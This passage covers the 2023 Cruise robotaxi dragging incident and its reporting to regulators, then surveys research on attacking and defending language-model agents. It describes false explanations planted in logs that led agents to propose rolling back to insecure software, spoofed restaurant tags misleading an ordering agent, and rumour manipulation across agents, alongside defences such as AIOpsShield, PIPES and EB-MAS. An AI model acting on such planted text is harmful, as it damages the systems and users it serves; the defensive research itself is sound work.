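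Cruise (2024), majority-owned by General Motors, released two reports on these events. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from both and drew his own conclusions about safety.

### From first detection to final stop

A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit the pedestrian first and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The table gives times in seconds relative to the Cruise car's impact with her.

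| Time | What happened or what the sensors recorded | What the car's software did |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | LiDAR detects the pedestrian | Labels her correctly and tracks her |
| −4.8 | She and the Nissan are on converging paths | Predicts both paths, but doesn't consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | A camera captures the Nissan hitting her | Predicts that neither will enter the car's lane |
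| −2.0 | She is tumbling over the Nissan | Loses her track, then recognizes her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane, 6.55 metres ahead | Doesn't brake |
| −0.25 | Something occupies the space ahead | Brakes and steers right for an unidentified object |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 30 km/h | Registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her, and the anti-lock brakes activate | Continues braking |
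| 1.78 | The car stops | Looks for a place to pull over |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again | Carries out the pullover |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips, and traction control activates | Continues the pullover |
| 5.8 | The left rear wheel's rotation no longer matches the others' | Diagnoses a malfunction and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good | Has still not identified a person underneath |

Exponent calculates that the car could have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had requested braking by the time she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. The car took another 0.53 seconds to respond and covered about 4.4 of the remaining 6.55 metres in that time. Exponent also concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with its calculation, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the car's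 last chance to avoid her.

### Why the software registered a side impact

The collision software located impacts using the tracked positions of nearby objects just before contact. The pedestrian was so close to the car that its body blocked most of the view of the LiDARs that supplied those positions. They could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

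According to Exponent, the car's failure to recognize her as a person made no difference at this stage, because the collision software treats pedestrians and unidentified objects alike. The wrong position did matter, because the software responds to a frontal impact with an emergency stop but to a side impact with a stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place and the car drove on.

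Cruise later recalled the software. According to the recall report published by NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, the cars could wrongly try to pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of them. A separate NHTSA document lists 950 affected vehicles.

### The evidence against a side impact

The car had several pieces of evidence that did not fit its conclusion:

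- A quarter of a second before the impact, it had braked for an object directly ahead.
- It had tracked a pedestrian until the Nissan hit her, and had lost her track about a second later.
- Its anti-lock brakes activated as the front wheel ran over her.
- A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.
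- During the pullover, the left front wheel spun at perhaps 32 km/h, by Koopman's reading of the data, although the car never went faster than about 12 km/h.

Some of this evidence is weak by itself, because hard braking can activate anti-lock brakes and a wheel can spin on a slippery road. The camera view was much stronger evidence, and it did not depend on the LiDARs, which were blocked. Comparing the tracked position with the object the car had just braked for might also have exposed the error before the car moved again.

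One conflict did stop the car. The left rear wheel was rotating differently from the others, and the difference accumulated until the software diagnosed a malfunction. In effect this was a consistency check on telemetry, which detected that something was wrong but not the cause. It probably prevented worse injuries, since the pullover could have continued for up to 30 metres. Exponent calls the response an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that the car slowed gradually, and it took another three seconds to come to rest.

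Koopman argues that the car should have needed a remote operator's permission to move again. It moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff connected to its video and audio within five seconds of the impact, so waiting about three seconds longer would have given a person the chance to look first. Notes from an internal Cruise review suggest this could have helped, since one operator reported seeing the pedestrian land on the bonnet and another reported seeing the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not confirm these accounts because one operator declined an interview and the other did not respond.

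### What people learned afterwards

Investigators had physical evidence that did not depend on the car's sensors or software. A contractor who reached the scene that night found blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car's final position. The contractor took more than 100 photos and videos, some of which showed the trail along the road, but they did not reach Cruise's incident database until about 2:23 the next morning.

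At 3:45 a.m., a Cruise engineer worked out from the car's short collision recording and its movement data that it had probably driven one or two car lengths with the pedestrian underneath. A 45-second video from nine cameras, which showed the dragging, had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but staff didn't know because the system notified them only after it had processed all the car's data, at 6:28 a.m. Another engineer noted that outsiders could reach the same conclusion by comparing video from before the impact with bystanders' footage of where the car finally stopped.

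Exponent's analysis took until December. It identified the car's error about the impact location and the map error, and found no failure of a sensor, computer or other component that could have contributed to the accident. A self-test that looked only for broken parts would have found nothing wrong.

Exponent's reconstruction is detailed, but it contradicts itself about when the Nissan's brake lights came on. The summary gives the time as 0.1 seconds after the Nissan hit the pedestrian, while the video analysis gives it as 0.1 seconds after she separated from the Nissan, which is about 1.7 seconds later.

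### What Cruise showed the regulators

By the morning of 3 October, Cruise's leaders knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Staff planned to show regulators the 45-second video and answer questions, but not to bring up the dragging themselves.

| Audience | What Cruise provided | Did Cruise explain the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| News media, 3 October | A 21-second video that ended around the impact | No |
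| NHTSA, 3 October | The full video, interrupted during the meeting, then a copy that afternoon | No |
| California's vehicle regulator, 3 October | Disputed; a copy of the full video followed on 13 October | No |
| City police, fire and transport agencies, 3 October | The full video, without interruptions | Yes, when officials asked |
| California Public Utilities Commission, 19 October | The full video and a written account | It described the pullover but not the dragging |

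The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says that the footage it saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the later movement from another agency. Several Cruise employees recalled that the DMV had seen the full video, one agreed with the DMV, and others could not remember.

The presenter had the full video and shared his screen for more than 20 minutes, but a forensic review of his computer could not establish which version he played or whether he played it to the end. Quinn Emanuel thinks that he probably played, or tried to play, the full video and that a poor internet connection may have hidden the dragging. The firm did not interview the regulators.

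The meeting with city agencies suggests how much the interruptions and the silence mattered. When the video played properly, a fire department official noticed that the car had stopped and then moved again, and asked to see it several more times. Two of the four Cruise employees there, who were watching it for the first time, also noticed the second movement.

On 13 October, Cruise first answered the DMV's request for more footage with a nine-minute video from six cameras. The video left out the lower front cameras, which showed the impact and the pullover most clearly. Officials suspected footage was missing and asked for the 45-second version, which Cruise uploaded that day. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

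Cruise's written reports were also incomplete. NHTSA requires a description of events before, during and after a crash, but Cruise omitted the pullover and the dragging from its first two reports and stated in the second that there were no updates. It added the missing facts in a third report on 3 November, after General Motors pressed for them.

Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence it had reviewed did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Later events make that conclusion look weaker. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced that Cruise had agreed to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to Claims Journal (2024). NHTSA had already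 fined it $1.5 million for incomplete reporting (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, 2024). The criminal case concerned the written report, so it does not settle what the DMV saw on 3 October.

Cruise held most of the evidence throughout this dispute. Police let it take the car back to its premises instead of impounding it, in exchange for a copy of a 14-second video that did not show the dragging. Cruise then downloaded the car's data and chose which cameras and which seconds of footage to show. Exponent also relied on data from Cruise and states that it can't guarantee the data were accurate or complete. Much of the description of the sensors and collision software is blacked out in Exponent's published report, which makes its findings harder for outsiders to check.

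### How a log can reveal later changes

A hash chain can help a regulator tell whether anyone has altered or shortened a recording it receives from the company under investigation. A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. Changing the data even slightly gives a completely different hash, and with a modern function it is impractical to find other data with the same hash.

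In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both its own content and the previous entry's hash:

hash of entry n = H(content of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Here is a simplified log of the Cruise collision, with invented four-character hashes (real ones are much longer):

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 s: side impact | 0000 | 3f9a |
| 2 | 1.78 s: car stopped | 3f9a | b207 |
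| 3 | 1.83 s: car moving again | b207 | 61ce |

If someone later changes entry 1 to "frontal impact" to hide the software's mistake, its hash becomes c4d8. Entry 2 still contains 3f9a, so anyone who checks the chain can find the change.

Someone who controls the whole log can repair the chain. They put c4d8 into entry 2 and recalculate its hash, which becomes 90be. They then put 90be into entry 3, whose hash becomes 17a3. All three entries are consistent again, and nothing in the log reveals the change.

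Deleting entry 3 is even easier, because the first two entries still form a valid chain. The log then ends with the car's first stop, which is also where the DMV says its video ended.

Detecting either change requires evidence outside the company's control. If the car had sent the final hash, 61ce, to a regulator straight after the collision, the regulator could compare it with the log it received later. The altered log ends in 17a3 and the shortened one in b207, so neither would match. Alternatively, an independent service could sign the hash and the time it arrived. The company's own signature would not be enough, because the company could also sign a changed log.

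The outside copy protects only what the log contained when the car sent it. If the car sends a hash once a minute, someone with control of the recorder has up to a minute to change an entry unnoticed. The regulator also needs the original data, because a slowed-down or re-encoded video has a different hash even if nobody has removed anything. With a separate hash for each second of footage, the regulator could verify an original 14-second excerpt and see that 31 more seconds existed.

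A hash chain can't correct data that were false when the car recorded them. Entry 1 reads "side impact" because the software classified the collision that way, and the chain preserves the mistake. Only other evidence, such as the camera's view of the pedestrian's legs, can show that the entry is wrong. Investigators should add their correction as a new entry and leave the original in place, because they also need a record of the software's classification at the time. A hash chain also can't correct false content that an attacker gets into a log before software agents read it.

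### What UN Regulation No. 157 requires

UN Regulation No. 157 sets recording requirements for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-type roads while a human driver stays available to take over. The regulation did not apply to the Cruise car because the car was driving in a city without a human driver, and because the United States does not use the UN system of vehicle approval.

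The regulation's 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023, extended it to lane changes and to speeds of up to 130 km/h. Under that version, each car must have a Data Storage System for Automated Driving, which records when:

- the driver or the system switches automated driving on or off
- the system asks the driver to take over
- the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input
- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends
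- the car detects a collision, or the event data recorder receives a trigger
- the system begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a stop if the driver doesn't take over
- a severe failure occurs in the system or the vehicle
- a lane change starts, ends or is abandoned.

Countries amend the regulation regularly, so anyone who needs the exact list should check for later changes.

Each entry must include the date, a time accurate to within one second and, where relevant, the reason for the event. If several events have the same time stamp, the record must preserve their order. The data must remain readable after a serious crash, and the manufacturer must protect them against manipulation such as deletion. The regulation does not require a hash chain or a copy held by someone else.

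The storage system does not have to keep camera images or point clouds. The separate event data recorder stores measurements such as speed for a few seconds around a crash.

If the Cruise car had carried such a storage system, the record would probably have shown a detected collision followed by a minimum-risk manoeuvre. It would not have shown where the pedestrian was, and one-second time stamps are too coarse to reveal a stop of less than a tenth of a second. But the order of the two entries would have given a regulator reason to ask what the car did after the impact, even if the video ended at the first stop.

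## Software agents that rely on logs, telemetry and one another

Companies increasingly use software agents to diagnose faults in their websites and networks. These agents are built on language models, AI systems that process and produce text, and can use tools to search records, run commands or restart a service. They depend on records that other software writes, and outsiders can insert their own text into some of those records.

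### What an agent can observe

An agent in IT operations works mainly from three kinds of record:

- Metrics are measurements over time, such as the share of requests that fail each minute.
- Traces follow one request through all the services that handle it.
- Logs describe single events, such as a failed login, often in free text.

Engineers in this field use "telemetry" for all three, a broader meaning than it has for vehicles. The agent also receives tool responses, such as command output, web pages or emails.

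*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes how such an agent typically works. An alert starts the agent, for example when more than 100 requests fail within a minute. The agent queries the telemetry over several rounds, settles on a cause, and then either recommends a remedy to a person or carries it out.

Metrics, traces and logs are often less independent of one another than a camera and a LiDAR are. Some systems calculate metrics by counting log entries, so a metric calculated from a false log will always match that log. One program may also collect all three kinds of record.

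An accurate log can also mislead a language model. When someone tries to log in under an unknown name, many applications record the name exactly as typed, even if it contains a false statement. A hash chain would preserve that entry unchanged. But the model reads the visitor's text together with the application's own words, and may treat the false statement as something the application found.

### False explanations in accurate logs

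Pasquini and colleagues tested whether an outsider could exploit this. They assumed an attacker who could use only the public parts of a system and knew nothing about its agent. The attacker's requests caused errors and left text in the telemetry that gave a plausible but false cause for them. The text also suggested a harmful remedy, such as returning a program to an old version with known security flaws.

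They ran 180 trials with three demonstration applications, two agent designs and two language models. The agent proposed the remedy the attacker wanted in about 90% of trials. The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1, which more often noticed that the text did not belong in a log. Later models may resist the attack even better, but the study did not include any.

The researchers also tried standard prompt injection, which is text that gives the model new instructions, such as to ignore its previous ones. None of these attempts worked, and the agent recognized just over half of them as malicious. False explanations seem to work better than instructions because they look like the evidence the agent is searching for. Two of three prompt-injection detectors missed every false explanation, and the third caught only 15%.

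The agents often added true details to the false diagnosis. In one case, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server, which the attacker's text had not mentioned, and included it in its report. Such details make a report more convincing to a human reviewer but are not evidence that the stated cause is right.

### Replacing outsiders' text with labels

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence called AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text before the agent reads the telemetry:

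1. Before the agent goes into service, the software sends a harmless marker through every public input it can find.
2. It searches all the telemetry for the marker, which shows which fields outsiders can write to.
3. A language model writes a template for each affected type of entry, separating the outsiders' text from the rest.
4. In operation, the software replaces that text with a label such as "User#12".

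The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can tell that fifty failed logins used the same username. Human investigators can still read the original entry.

The set-up produced 228 templates for the three applications. When the researchers repeated the attacks, none succeeded. This test favoured the defence because the set-up and the attack used the same software to find public inputs, so the attack was unlikely to reach one that the set-up had missed. The researchers argue that defenders have the advantage anyway, since they know their own system's code.

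AIOpsShield had little measured effect on normal work. With no attack under way, the agent completed 18 of 36 runs without it and 17 with it, but that is too few runs to rule out a moderate loss. The faults were also internal, such as a wrong network port or a missing database user, where visitors' text hardly matters. But if a particular product name crashed a shop's search page, the label would hide the text the agent needed to see.

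AIOpsShield can't protect the agent if an attacker corrupts its tools or another of its sources. It may also fail on telemetry without a regular structure, and the researchers recommend checking the templates by hand.

### Comparing metrics, traces and logs

A consistency check could catch some false telemetry without knowing who wrote it. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a review of agents that operate networks and IT systems, propose one that compares the three kinds of record. Software extracts comparable features from the metrics, traces and logs, written φₘ, φₜ and φₗ, and calculates a distance d between them. The records count as consistent if

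d(φₘ, φₜ, φₗ) ≤ δ

where δ is a fixed limit. If the distance exceeds the limit, the system asks for more confirmation or reduces the agent's autonomy, for example by letting it investigate but not change anything.

Suppose each record gives an estimate of the share of requests that failed in the last ten minutes, and the estimates normally differ by about 1 percentage point. The metrics give 2%, the traces 3% and the logs 14%. The largest gap is 12 points, or 12 times the normal difference, so it would trigger a check whose limit is 4 times the normal difference. Bilal and colleagues recommend setting the limit on unmanipulated data before testing it against attacks. Otherwise a designer could tune the limit to the attacks in the test.

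The paper proposes the check but gives no detection or false-alarm rate for it. It suggests measuring how often the check detects inconsistent records and how often the agent still chooses a wrong remedy. It also states that agreement between records does not establish that they are true.

The check would probably miss the manipulation that Pasquini and colleagues tested. Those requests really did fail, so the metrics, traces and logs would all show the same errors. The explanation for the errors was false, but comparing error rates would not test it. A more specific test might do better. For instance, if the log text attributes the errors to the database, the test could check whether the traces show requests failing there. The proposed check is better suited to detecting a compromised device that reports false values in one kind of record.

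Bilal and colleagues also propose a gate that the language model can't bypass. Before the agent changes anything, software separate from the model checks that policy allows the change, that the system would still meet its requirements afterwards, and that the evidence is consistent and has a known origin. A rule against installing outdated programs could stop the harmful remedy even if the agent accepted the false diagnosis.

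### How PIPES screens a tool response

*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) addresses a similar problem in tool responses. A single response often mixes text from several parties without showing who wrote which part. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to order from the highest-rated restaurant. The delivery platform rates one restaurant 4.5 and another 3.9, but the lower-rated restaurant uses the descriptive tags it controls to claim a platform rating of 4.9. An agent that accepts this claim will order from the wrong restaurant. A guardrail that reviews only the agent's actions may approve the order because it appears to match the user's request.

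PIPES screens the response before the agent receives it:

1. It divides the response into units that each have one source, such as a field in a restaurant listing, an email or a product review.
2. It gives each unit a provenance label and a prior, which is a description of what that unit should contain. Tags, for example, come from the restaurant and should describe its food.
3. A language model looks for units that go beyond their prior or contradict a more trusted source.
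4. The system removes those units, adds a warning, blocks the whole response or asks a person, depending on how the operator has set it up.

For structured responses, the priors are set in advance. Ordinary software checks numbers and fixed choices, which PIPES then treats as trusted. The false tag fails both tests in step 3, because a tag shouldn't state a platform rating and this one contradicts the real rating.

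PIPES bases its prior for an email on the agent's preceding steps, because an email can be about almost anything and a fixed prior would be too broad to help. If the agent opened an inbox to find a login code from GitHub, the prior is that the email will contain a code and come from GitHub. Where it can, PIPES identifies the sender from the email application's own records rather than from claims in the message.

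A unit either passes or fails, and a low-trust source alone is not enough to make it fail. Unlike the trust scores used for connected vehicles, provenance and priors do not give a unit a graded weight. In the experiments, PIPES removed every failed unit completely and passed the others on unchanged.

### Results and cost of PIPES

Kariyappa and colleagues tested PIPES on 195 attack cases from two sets of simulated tasks, including food delivery, travel booking, shopping and work on GitHub. The attacker was a language model with up to ten attempts per case. After each failure, it received the agent's reasoning and the defence's verdict so it could adapt to both. The table averages the results over six groups of tasks, for agents built on two models. "Tasks" is the average score on tasks without an attack.

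| Defence | Gemma 4: attacks succeeded | Gemma 4: tasks | GPT-5.6 Luna: attacks succeeded | GPT-5.6 Luna: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 90.6% | 21.6% | 84.0% |
| Review of each action | 21.0% | 82.5% | 14.8% | 76.2% |
| PromptArmor, which removes injected instructions | 33.7% | 91.2% | 10.7% | 83.6% |
| DRIFT, which also checks actions against a plan | 11.4% | 83.1% | 7.1% | 79.5% |
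| PIPES | 2.3% | 92.5% | 1.1% | 86.5% |

PIPES let through only four attacks on the Gemma agent and three on the Luna agent. The slightly higher task scores with PIPES may be due to chance, because three of the six groups contained only 20 tasks each.

The choice of cases helped PIPES. For 135 of the 195, the researchers excluded any attack goal that ordinary content in the field could have brought about. This was reasonable because they wanted to study claims that exceed a source's authority, but these cases therefore left out false statements that fit the field. Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that such a statement can pass if it comes from the expected source and contradicts nothing more trusted. For example, a restaurant could falsely tag its noodles as mild. The researchers also didn't test attacks that change several parts of a response together or corrupt the provenance labels.

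PIPES needs one extra call to a language model for each response it screens. The paper gives no figures for the added time or price. The agents in the AIOps study could take up to 35 actions per incident, so screening every response could mean 35 extra calls. Someone also has to prepare the priors, because existing tools don't supply them. The researchers prepared theirs from tool documentation and sample responses.

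Nobody has reported testing PIPES on the telemetry attacks. It might catch them, since a username field should not contain a diagnosis or a repair instruction. But it would probably accept a plausible but false error code from a compromised service if the code appeared in a field meant for error codes.

### Three reports of one log entry

Agents that work together often share conclusions instead of the underlying records. Suppose the chance of a database fault is 1%, and a log entry then appears that is ten times as likely if the database is faulty as if it isn't. An agent that reads the entry should raise its estimate to about 9%. If three agents read the same entry and each reports a database fault, a program that treats their reports as independent will multiply the odds by ten three times and arrive at about 91%. The correct figure is still about 9%, because there is only one observation.

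Having three agents read the same log entry can help catch a misreading by one of them, but it can't show whether the entry itself is true. Trust scores don't solve this problem, because all three agents may honestly and accurately report a false entry.

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents sharing one feed of information accepted rumours more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or used a judge with access to the original material. Summaries make the problem worse because they pass on the conclusion but may omit its source. The paper suggests recording which pieces of evidence support a conclusion and which connections an agent added.

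*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that three agents may provide much less independent information than their three messages suggest if they use the same family of models, document collection or tool. It also finds that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even if nothing confirms the claim. Provenance therefore has to come from a record that the sender can't write to.

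*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes a strict rule for counting sources. A program traces each claim back to its original sources, called roots. Two claims count as independent only if each has at least one recognized root and they share no roots. Three differently worded reports of one log entry share a root, so they can't confirm one another.

A formula by Wu, which *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes, allows for partial dependence. If m reports share an origin, each gets the weight

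1 / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

where ρ is 0 if the reports are independent and 1 if they only repeat one another. Three reports then count as three when ρ is 0, as 1.5 when it is 0.5 and as one when it is 1. With ρ at 0.5, even a thousand reports count as slightly less than two. The difficulty is choosing ρ, since the reports don't reveal how far the agents' errors overlap.

### Auditable belief updates

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose keeping such a record each time an agent changes its mind. By "belief" they mean a stored conclusion that guides what the agent does, and they make no claim about its inner life. Their system, EB-MAS, handles each change in three stages:

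1. Propose: a language model extracts the new claim, its evidence and how much it should change the stored belief.
2. Verify: software checks identifiers, senders, time stamps and signatures, then traces the evidence to its roots. Several reports with the same root count as one source. If information about the source is missing or contradictory, an important change has to wait.
3. Commit: the system accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for further checks or rejects it. It records the reason.

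The system limits the size of an accepted change to

B = η · Q · (1 − u) · (1 − r)

Here Q is the quality of the evidence, including its independence, u is the uncertainty about the claim, r measures signs of manipulation such as urgency or unsupported repetition, and η sets the scale. With invented values of η = 1, u = 0.2 and r = 0.1, good evidence (Q = 0.8) allows a change of up to 0.58. If tracing the roots shows that three reports come from a single source and Q falls to 0.3, the limit drops to 0.22.

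EB-MAS also compares each belief with all the evidence collected for it so far. This is meant to stop small changes from adding up to a conclusion the evidence doesn't support, much as SAVIOR's cumulative score detects small errors that persist. For groups of agents, Li and colleagues propose a further factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the influence of agreement when the sources are related or the agents seem to be coordinating.

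The most relevant experiment tested a single GPT-4o mini agent that received information over four rounds. Some attacks repeated a claim from one root source or used several related root sources. Others gradually changed the meaning of a trusted source's claim, or built up more confidence than the evidence justified. The table shows how many unsafe changes each system stored and how many legitimate ones it blocked.

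| Defence | Unsafe changes stored (240 attacks) | Legitimate changes blocked (219) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
| List of verified sources | 24 | 0 |
| Classifier trained on provenance | 20 | 10 |
| EB-MAS without root tracing or the cumulative check | 74 | 0 |
| Full EB-MAS | 0 | 0 |

Without root tracing and the cumulative check, EB-MAS stored as many unsafe changes as an agent with no defence. Its advantage in this test therefore depended on these two checks. But the researchers removed both together, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from preventing double counting.

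The experiment also doesn't show how EB-MAS performs when several agents exchange reports, and the paper doesn't test the factor for group agreement separately. Li and colleagues leave forged provenance and corrupted source registries to future work. In an easier test, EB-MAS stopped all 400 attacks on an agent's choice of tools, but so did a simple list of trusted tools. The paper's graphs of belief changes over time come from simulations with assumed behaviour, so they illustrate the idea but aren't evidence that it works.

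For root tracing to work, the provenance record has to link each telemetry entry to the request that produced its text. In one application that Pasquini and colleagues attacked, a single request often left the attacker's text in several telemetry entries. If the program treats each entry as a root, one visitor's false explanation looks like several independent findings. Even with links to the requests, an attacker who sends them from several addresses may look like several visitors.
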